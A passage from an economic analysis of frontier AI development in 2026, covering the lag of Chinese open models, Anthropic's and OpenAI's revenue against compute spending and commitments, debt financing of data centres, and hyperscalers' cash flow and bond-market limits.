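| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

Four months is therefore near the low end. The benchmark study found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, as one would expect from Amodei's account of a temporary opening. The gap in January 2025 is thus a poor guide to how easily followers can keep up.

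### Chips, cash and Chinese release dates

DeepSeek's later finances also count against the idea that frontier development had become cheap. In June 2026 it closed its first round of outside funding, which *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) puts at about $7.4 billion, more than a thousand times the reported cost of V3's training run. *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (TechNews, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the money would support the company's expensive AI development. DeepSeek's introduction to V4 has no table of training costs like the one that opened its V3 report.

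Money buys fewer chips in China than elsewhere because US rules restrict sales of the best ones. Chinese developers have partly avoided those rules by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the US has also required licences when data centres abroad use advanced US chips to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it completely loses access to chips abroad.

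Z.ai has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. If the source is right, followers kept their costs low partly through access to the leaders' models, which the leaders can restrict.

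Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models three to four times that size. Chinese developers can evidently still improve their models when short of chips. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

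### Easier entry and shorter leads

Catching up with the frontier is cheap, which has made it easier to build a useful model. R1 attracted attention but few paying uses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are open models catching up* that this changed in the summer of 2026, when Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 became able to do many of the coding and agent tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue. In August, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice what OpenAI was handling for software developers at the end of March, though cheap models earn less per token.

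Leading the frontier is still difficult. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Selling models that are a few months behind has also been a much smaller business so far, even when those models do well on tests. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

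But followers do not need large revenue to reduce a leader's profit. Suppose each month of progress lets the leader sell new kinds of work that bring in $100 million of gross profit a month, until an open model can do the same work and competition removes the profit. The leader then has only as many months' worth of profitable work as its lead lasts:

monthly gross profit = lead in months × $100 million

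A four-month lead brings in $400 million a month and an eight-month lead $800 million. For a company that hopes to fund each generation with revenue from the last, halving the lead halves the money available for the next model.

Real customers switch more slowly than this, because some need the best model whatever it costs, and others trust their supplier or would have to rebuild their software. Still, in a discussion under the benchmark study, one programmer with access to Claude Opus 4.6 reports sometimes using a small Qwen model instead, because it handles routine work well and forces its user to keep track of the code. Once a cheap model is good enough for a task, customers need some other reason to pay more for a better one.

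A longer lead over Chinese developers would help frontier companies only a limited amount, because they also compete with one another. GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back its development cost, but OpenAI replaced it after four, when Google was already a strong rival. OpenAI would have faced that competition even if chip limits and safeguards against distillation had kept open models nine months behind.

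## Whether revenue is keeping up with spending

Company accounts measure what frontier developers earn more directly than estimates of their lead over rivals do. Anthropic's revenue now covers its compute bill, but OpenAI's does not. Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, and added the third quarter in an amendment a week later. OpenAI's figures come mostly from press reports.

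### Anthropic's last five quarters

The quarterly revenue and operating results below are from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) or are calculated from its half-year totals. The last column is a ratio Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives for two of the quarters. The figures for late 2025 are approximate.

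| Quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.1 billion | – | about $3 billion | just under $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$974 million | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$567 million | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 |

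Revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and until the middle of 2026 it grew much faster than compute costs. In the third quarter, revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before, while compute costs rose nearly 80%.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the operating loss. The first was that it bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half the quarter's total, under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same compute on long contracts would have cost $1.7 billion less, turning the loss into a $1.1 billion profit. The second was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Nolan reports that the company's adjusted profit, which excludes that charge and share-based pay, was 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

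Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the quarter's revenue, but sales growth would have slowed to 52% even without them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time. He also mentions a possible seasonal lull and customers' concerns about data retention. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

### Losses that used no cash

Anthropic's net losses are far larger than its operating losses. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) attributes $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

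A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion in return for shares worth $1 billion, and the company's value then triples. The company now owes shares worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion expense, although it has paid nothing and its sales are unchanged. This loss grows as investors value Anthropic more highly. It reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company, but not the cash available for the next model.

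Cash flow is a better guide to whether revenue is keeping up with spending. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, and capital expenditure took only $482 million of it, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Capital expenditure was so low because Anthropic rented nearly all its hardware. According to Tully, that is about to change, because Anthropic now plans to buy chips for some data centres that other companies will operate.

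### The self-financing test

The self-financing condition requires one generation's gross profit to cover the cost of the next. To apply it to a whole company, assume that the models on sale earn their gross profit while the company develops their successors. The condition is then

revenue − inference ≥ R&D compute

and moving inference to the other side gives

revenue ≥ inference + R&D compute

The right-hand side is total spending on compute. If compute is the only cost counted, a company meets the condition whenever its revenue exceeds that spending, however it divides its chips between customers and research. Anthropic's revenue passed its compute spending in the first quarter of 2026.

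The stricter test is whether revenue covers all costs, including salaries. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Without the donation charge, it would have made a small profit. In 2025 it lost more than $8 billion on revenue of almost $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic's revenue now covers roughly all of its spending, including research on its next models, which costs several times what it did last year.

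Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales makes its ratio of revenue to spending look better. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's platform for $100 and the platform keeps, say, $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost. OpenAI would count $80 as revenue for an equivalent sale. The operating result is the same under both methods, so it is the safer figure for comparing the two companies.

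Whether Anthropic's revenue keeps covering its spending depends on how fast each grows. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company's compute spending has quadrupled annually since 2023, or 41% a quarter. Revenue grew slightly faster than that even in the weak third quarter. But if revenue growth slowed to 30% a quarter while compute spending returned to its trend, revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.70 to about $1.20 within a year. Salaries and other costs, excluding the donation charge, added about 55 cents per dollar of compute in the third quarter. At that ratio, revenue would no longer cover costs, and Anthropic would again need outside money.

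### OpenAI's gap

OpenAI's revenue covers neither its operating costs nor its compute spending. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. OpenAI would have needed about twice the revenue to break even with the same costs. Brockman said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. At that rate, it earned about 80 cents of revenue per dollar of compute, or less if it spends more of the money late in the year.

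You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, roughly as fast as its revenue. If revenue and all costs triple again, the quarterly loss also triples, to about $33 billion, and investors have to supply more money every year. To close the gap, OpenAI needs revenue to grow faster than spending for a while, as Anthropic's did when its revenue per dollar of compute tripled in six months.

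However, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Two months is too short to establish a trend, especially from unpublished figures, but a company whose compute bill triples every year can't sustain flat revenue for long.

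In September, news outlets had widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that the $20 billion difference arose because the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Counted that way, OpenAI's revenue was about level with Anthropic's, which was $68 billion annualized in the third quarter. But OpenAI cannot buy chips with the money its partners keep, so $50 billion is the right figure for the self-financing test.

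### Everyone else

The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Based on the two American companies' August figures, that is around $10 billion a year, which would pay for little more than one gigawatt of compute and leave almost nothing for salaries.

Direct sales also understate what AI is worth to some of these companies. Epoch AI identifies five sources of income: consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect gains in cloud computing and advertising.

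Outside China the market is just as concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that every other dedicated model developer, including France's Mistral and xAI before SpaceX acquired it, had annualized revenue below $1 billion when figures were last available. The evidence that AI revenue can pay for frontier models comes from two companies, and only one is close to breaking even.

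### A surge or a lasting pace

You and Bye tracked the two companies' combined annualized revenue:

| Date | Combined annualized revenue | Growth since the previous date, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

Growth normally slows as companies of this size expand, but it sped up at these two. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 jump may have happened because coding agents became good enough for serious work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT caused a similar jump earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, then threefold in 2024. If coding agents follow the same course, growth will slow until models reach the next threshold of ability, perhaps when they can handle large projects or most office work.

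Revenue growth showed signs of slowing in 2026 even before the weak third quarter. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months, to about $55 billion, and took around four more months to double again. Anthropic had reportedly reached an annualized $65 billion by the end of July, and its revenue for the full third quarter implies an annualized $68 billion, which suggests modest growth in August and September. Reported annualized figures are rough, though, and companies do not all calculate them the same way.

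Earlier signs of a slowdown have proved misleading. Epoch AI noted in an earlier update that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from tenfold to sevenfold a year since July 2025, and that both companies reportedly expected slower growth in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter.

Wider adoption of existing models could also keep revenue growing for a while. You and Bye estimate that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then. That revenue would help justify the chips already bought, but it would arrive over several years, and a developer that quadruples its compute spending every year needs the money much sooner.

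### What $895 billion of commitments requires

Anthropic has promised to pay about $895.4 billion under purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The total has risen quickly. Reports on a draft of the prospectus in early October gave at least $518 billion, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) found $542–567 billion in the version published on 26 October. The latest total also includes leases that have not started and contracts signed after September.

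The payments are spread over almost two decades:

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | $30 billion |

Some of the contracts have take-or-pay terms, which oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it leaves the chips idle. A company that signs a ten-year contract based on a sales forecast has to find the money elsewhere if the customers don't appear, whereas one that rents chips by the month can return them. About $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that start only if certain conditions are met, which leaves about $680 billion that is harder to escape. Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion more under arrangements with no fixed amount.

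The payments due in the first year, $69.8 billion, are slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. To cover the later payments without worsening its finances, Anthropic would need to keep earning about $1.70 per dollar of compute. At $116 billion of compute a year, it would need about $197 billion in revenue, nearly three times the current rate. To reach that by the spring of 2029, the middle of the later payment period, revenue would have to grow about 47% a year, which is as much as it grew in the third quarter alone.

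If revenue instead stayed at $68 billion a year, the company could keep paying until about the summer of 2029. Its other cash costs come to about $18 billion a year, so it would be short by about $20 billion in the first year and $66 billion a year after that. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September to cover the gap. Tully expects the stock-market listing to raise another $100 billion, enough for a further year and a half. The company could also try to rent out chips it did not need, although a general fall in demand for AI would lower the rent it could charge.

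Anthropic's commitments are large compared with its revenue, but smaller than it would need if its compute spending kept growing at the past rate. If that spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach an annual rate of $160 billion by late 2027 and $640 billion by late 2028, while the signed contracts support an average of $116 billion a year. Anthropic can therefore meet its obligations while growing much more slowly than it has, but to keep compute spending on trend it would have to sign much larger contracts and earn or raise the money for them.

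OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic to set against a similar burden. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its compute commitments at $750 billion in September. That is 15 years of revenue at the November rate, compared with 13 for Anthropic. OpenAI's operations already lose money, and most of these payments are not yet due.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to buying compute, but its customers have not made matching commitments to buy its services. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the compute commitments would put heavy pressure on margins if demand slowed, because customers can leave at any time. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends directly on how much customers use its models. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who pay by use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in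 $6.9 billion.

In 2025 two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue, about $550 million apiece. Anthropic did not name them, but some investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that use models from several developers. If so, each can move its users to another model when Claude becomes worse value, without making them change tools. 程 also reports that many of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contract.

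The customer base has widened since then. In September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 that each brought in over $10 million. Losing one large customer would therefore matter less now. But Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it had a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much. Most of its growth has probably come from existing customers using more, and they can cut their use without cancelling anything.

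Sales to other AI companies carry an additional risk, because those customers may be paying with investors' money. Suppose a coding start-up raises $1 billion from venture investors and pays half of it to Anthropic for the use of Claude. Anthropic records $500 million of revenue. If investors lose confidence in AI, the start-up buys less at the same time as Anthropic finds it harder to raise money itself. Revenue from businesses that use Claude to improve their own work is less exposed to this risk.

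Anthropic's relations with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are even more complicated. Forlini reports that all three supply its compute, compete with it, have invested in it and buy its models. They could keep scarce chips for their own AI products, and they can learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Anthropic is trying to depend less on them through Anthropic Direct, its programme for dedicated data centres. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent under five-year leases for the programme, and lenders are already making loans backed by such payments.

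### Margins and scarce chips

High gross margins help a developer pay for its next model, but they can fall a long way in a price war. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's gross margin was 40% in 2025. If 40% of its compute served customers in the third quarter of 2026, as Dylan Patel suggests is typical, inference cost $4 billion and the margin was about 76%. If the share was 60%, the margin was about 65%. Payments to cloud platforms would lower both estimates. The improvement since 2025 is large in any case, but margins this high leave competitors room to offer lower prices. The $600 million that Anthropic gave up in price cuts and discounts shows that competitors have started to do so.

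A shortage of chips has probably held revenue down. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) concluded that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, although the hyperscalers expected nearly $700 billion in capital expenditure that year. Some of that money pays for leases and power contracts that provide no compute until later. Epoch AI's estimate that demand for AI-generated text is outgrowing supply supports the same conclusion. If so, more chips would bring in more revenue, as Friar argues for OpenAI.

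Scarcity also supports prices, since customers who dislike one developer's prices may find that the others have no spare capacity. Once the data centres under construction open, Anthropic can replace its expensive short-term compute, but its rivals will also have more to sell. Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that chips are not always the main limit on sales. Its compute spending rose by nearly 80%, far more than its revenue, and the higher price of short-term compute explains only part of the difference. Either demand had weakened, or Anthropic used much of the extra compute for research that has not yet earned any revenue.

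## How far investors and lenders will pay ahead of revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay for far more compute than their current revenue could cover, and someone has to buy the chips and build the data centers first. A developer can raise the money by selling shares, but much of it now comes from investors who lend to a separate company that owns the hardware. They lend because the developer has promised to rent the hardware.

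The best-documented case is Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in US data centres. The company's annualized revenue was then below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it early in the year, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so the deals are good evidence of how much they will lend against forecast revenue.

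### How a lease becomes a loan

AI XPV Platform is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal. It borrows to buy Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic. Because it holds only the racks, the lease and the debt, lenders can see which payments and equipment back their loans. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment they could claim. Roughly $24 billion is due to be lent by summer 2027.

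The $34.5 billion comes in three parts, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes | before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | last |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose Anthropic still owes the full amount and the racks sell for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders receive that money, Broadcom pays them the remaining $15 billion they are owed, and the B lenders lose everything. If the racks sell for $32 billion instead, Broadcom pays nothing and the B lenders recover $2 billion. Broadcom's liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion, so even if the racks were worthless, the A1 and A2 lenders would lose only $1 billion, provided Broadcom could pay.

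Separate lenders lent $15.2 billion for the buildings, which are spread across five sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion and promised to finish construction. Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease as TeraWulf delivers each building, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

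### What the interest rates reveal

Lenders without Broadcom's promise wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest than those in A2. That difference gives a rough idea of how risky they think Anthropic is. Suppose the B lenders expect to lose everything in a default and want the same average return as the A2 lenders. The yearly chance of default, p, then satisfies

(1 − p) × 1.085 = 1.0575

This gives a default probability, p, of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five-year lease. If the B lenders expect to recover half their money, p rises to about 5% a year, or 23% over five years. They probably consider default less likely than that, because lenders also want to be compensated for uncertainty itself. These terms imply that Anthropic is a risky borrower but likely to repay.

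Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth, since A2 is also repaid earlier. If A2 had paid 8.5% as well, Anthropic's lease would have had to cover another $660 million of interest a year, which a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue can afford. But only 13% of the money came without a guarantee, and nobody knows whether lenders would have supplied the other $30 billion on the same terms. The promise may have done more to increase the size of the loan than to lower its interest rate.

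Lake Mariner's debt carries 7.75% interest even with Google's support. Google's promise takes effect only when each lease begins, so lenders depend on TeraWulf until then. Epoch AI suggests lenders want compensation for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support.

### Guarantors that depend on the same boom

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. In one deal, Anthropic did not have to raise the money for the hardware itself, and its revenue growth since then has made the lenders' decision look sound. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the first on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028.

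The guarantees would be weakest if demand for AI fell sharply, which is when lenders would need them most. Anthropic might then stop paying, buyers would offer little for used racks, and Broadcom would lose sales of new chips. The bond manager PIMCO (2026) warns more generally about circular financing, in which suppliers help fund their customers' purchases. Such demand can sustain an investment boom for a while, but in the end only spending by customers on useful work can justify the investment.

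PIMCO compares this with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers lent phone companies the money to buy switches and routers, which made demand look more durable than it was. Internet traffic grew more slowly than the companies had expected, and much of the investment lost money.

Anthropic's deal is safer for the supplier than those loans were. Outside investors provide the cash, and Broadcom's exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays. Broadcom and Google also have many other customers, so a default by Anthropic alone would be expensive for them but probably manageable.

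The arrangement is harder to repeat at the size its promoters have in mind. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost about $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the debt, it would be liable for up to $600 billion, and it would owe the most if many developers failed together. The platform can reach its full size only if lenders accept much more of the risk or other companies provide guarantees. Epoch AI expects lenders to be more willing to take that risk once the first loans have a record of payments.

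### What one gigawatt has to earn

These deals provide nearly everything needed to work out how much revenue a one-gigawatt data centre must bring in. The chips cost about $34.5 billion. The debt on the buildings comes to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, leaving aside whatever the site developers invested themselves. With equal yearly payments, a loan of P at interest rate r over n years costs

yearly payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

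Assume that the chips' owner pays an average of 6%, close to the blend of the three tranches, and repays the debt over the five-year lease. The chips then cost $8.2 billion a year. The buildings, at Lake Mariner's 7.75% over ten years, cost $1.6 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for operating a gigawatt site adds $0.9 billion, for a total of $10.7 billion a year. The total changes with the chips' useful life and the interest rate on their debt:

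| Interest on the chips | Chips last 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $15.4 billion | $10.7 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 8.5% | $16.0 billion | $11.2 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 12% | $16.8 billion | $12.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

Doubling the interest rate from 6% to 12% adds 13% to the yearly cost of a five-year chip, while cutting the chip's life from five years to three adds 44%. Higher interest rates alone would therefore do little to stop construction, but doubts about how long chips keep their value could have a large effect.

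The financial data company FactSet (2026) reports that hyperscalers assume their chips will last five or six years, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry expect three or four. Rental and second-hand prices so far support the longer estimate, since they have held up even for chips that Nvidia launched three to six years ago. But those prices partly reflect today's shortage, which new data centres would reduce.

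A developer also has to pay its staff and other bills. At Anthropic these added about 55 cents to each dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026. If that holds, each gigawatt has to bring in

1.55 × $10.7 billion ≈ $16.5 billion a year

OpenAI earned about $10.5 billion per gigawatt in 2025. At its best, Anthropic has earned the equivalent of about $20 billion per gigawatt, if 40% of its compute serves customers. Revenue from a gigawatt can therefore cover its cost at the best prices anyone has achieved, but not at OpenAI's 2025 average. The 20 gigawatts that Broadcom and its partners have in mind would need about $330 billion of revenue a year, three times what the two developers together were earning in August.

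### The hyperscalers' cash falls short

Epoch AI's trends have the hyperscalers' capital expenditure growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow growing 23%. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or about a quarter earlier or later depending on where the cash-flow trend starts.

The crossing happened on schedule, according to results that 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, compiled for four of the five companies. Two of them crossed earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied:

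| Company | Crossing on trend | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Together they fell $26 billion short. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) reports that Oracle's capital expenditure was 174% of its operating cash flow in its last financial year, so including Oracle would increase the shortfall. A single quarter's figures can be misleading. Alphabet's, for example, reflected a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of building up a stock of TPUs to sell. Amazon's shortfall has lasted longer. It was $42 billion over the twelve months to September, compared with a surplus of about $15 billion a year earlier.

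The shortfall has not yet made the companies cut back. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by the same four companies in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity.

Shareholders have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% after its results, the largest one-day fall in its history, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Disappointing advertising sales contributed to the fall. Meta's shares fell 7%, although its revenue and adjusted earnings beat forecasts. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) notes that Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities. The company is also creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening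 Mark Zuckerberg's control.

### Where the extra money has come from

Hyperscalers have mostly covered the difference by borrowing. New debt paid for 9% of their capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies had raised $255 billion from shares and bonds by June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

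Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, gives a later count for bonds alone. In the first eleven months of 2026, Amazon sold about $99 billion, Alphabet $80 billion, Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, and Microsoft none. Brill manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may own some of this debt.

Alphabet also sold shares in June, in an $84.75 billion offering that FactSet calls the largest ever by a listed company. Only $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI hardware. Most of the rest covers taxes on employees' share awards, although that leaves Alphabet more of its own cash to invest.

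The five companies have also signed leases worth another $820 billion or so that don't yet appear on their balance sheets. The leases are for data centres owned by other companies, which usually finance them with loans from private-credit funds, which lend directly to businesses instead of buying bonds. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capital expenditure for the current financial year. It needs much of this capacity for OpenAI, so its lenders depend indirectly on OpenAI, which loses money, much as Anthropic's lenders depend on Anthropic.

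Brill finds the borrowing less alarming than the totals suggest. Hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion, so the added debt equals a little over one year of the added earnings. But these earnings leave out the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and FactSet estimates that computing hardware now accounts for about 60% of capital expenditure, up from 43% in 2022. Chips need replacing within a few years, much sooner than railway track, so much of the extra income will have to be spent on new ones.

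### Where the ceiling lies

Lenders expect the gap to close by itself. Brill forecasts that hyperscalers' free cash flow will reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. The rating agency S&P is slightly more pessimistic. It expects all six companies it counts as hyperscalers, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*).

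Both forecasts assume that capital expenditure will grow more slowly from about 2028, and the analysts' consensus is that it will be nearly flat after 2027. The consensus for 2027 is $1.08 trillion, but other estimates are around $1.3 trillion, partly because some include more companies. Lenders are thus willing to fund the next two years of spending partly because they expect it to level off afterwards, which is what people who argue that funding will slow AI predict. Their forecasts are little evidence of whether they would fund continued growth.

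Continuing Epoch AI's two trends shows how much that would take. Suppose capital expenditure and operating cash flow were both running at $750 billion a year when they crossed in 2026:

| Years after the crossing | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Outside money needed that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| 2 | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
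| 3 | $3.7 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

For comparison, US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, or about $2.9 trillion at a yearly rate. The markets could supply the first year's money without much trouble. The second year's would take more than a third of current bond sales, and the third year's would take four-fifths. Many companies sell bonds only to repay old ones, so bond sales raise less new money than the total suggests. On these trends, the size of the bond market would limit how much the hyperscalers could borrow around 2028 or 2029, unless AI revenue raised their cash flow much faster than 23% a year.

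They could borrow from other sources, but none would move that date much. The International Monetary Fund estimated the entire private-credit market at about $2.1 trillion in 2023. The hyperscalers' $820 billion of future lease payments are already large by comparison, though they fall due over many years. Spending of $3.7 trillion would be about 3% of today's world output. PIMCO notes that US investment in equipment and software is already on course to pass its late-1990s peak as a share of gross domestic product.

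The bond market shows little strain so far. Companies with good credit ratings pay less than 0.8 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, according to Brill, and high overall yields attract buyers. But Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* shows that hyperscalers' share of new US investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) rose from 2% in 2024 to 11% in the first seven months of 2026. Investors usually limit how much of any one borrower's debt they hold, so some will reach their limits before the market as a whole runs short of money.

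Demand at individual bond sales has weakened a little. Amazon recently sought $25 billion from a bond sale, and investors offered 2.5 times that amount, down from 3.2 times at its March sale. Brill reports that lenders now prefer completed buildings to construction sites and want faster repayment, better lease terms and more collateral. Such terms slow construction even when money is plentiful, because someone else has to finance each project until it is finished.

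Credit ratings are a more immediate limit for Oracle. In July, S&P lowered its rating to BBB−, one step above junk. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold few or no junk bonds, so another downgrade would remove a large group of buyers just as Oracle needs to borrow more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are much further from junk status, with total debt of around one year's earnings or less. Lenders will therefore lend much less ahead of revenue to a company that borrows to serve OpenAI than to one with a search engine or a large retail business.

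Central banks worry more about borrowers failing to repay the money than about the money running out. In December 2025, the Bank of England warned that a sharp fall in asset prices could also cause losses on loans because of the growing links between AI companies and credit markets.

### What investors should pay if they expect automation

Today's spending on AI may be far too low relative to what AI might eventually earn. Epoch AI's GATE (2025) is a mathematical model of an economy in which AI gradually takes over human work. More compute and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of all tasks, and the extra output can pay for more chips. Investors in the model choose how much to spend now to gain later growth. If they expect wide automation, they should spend far more than companies do today.

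A simple calculation gives the intuition. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that AI will earn $5 trillion a year in profit for ten years, a fraction of the world's wages, and a 90% chance that it will earn nothing. Ignoring the delay, the average payoff is

0.1 × $5 trillion × 10 = $5 trillion

That is more than six times what the five hyperscalers are expected to spend in 2026. One possible reason is that investors consider wide automation much less likely, or much further away. If so, they could raise spending abruptly when new models change their minds, and forecasts based on their past caution would be wrong.

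But the owners of AI companies would receive only part of the economy-wide benefit modeled in GATE, because competition between developers would pass much of it to customers. An investor who expects AI to transform the economy can still doubt that any particular company will profit from it.

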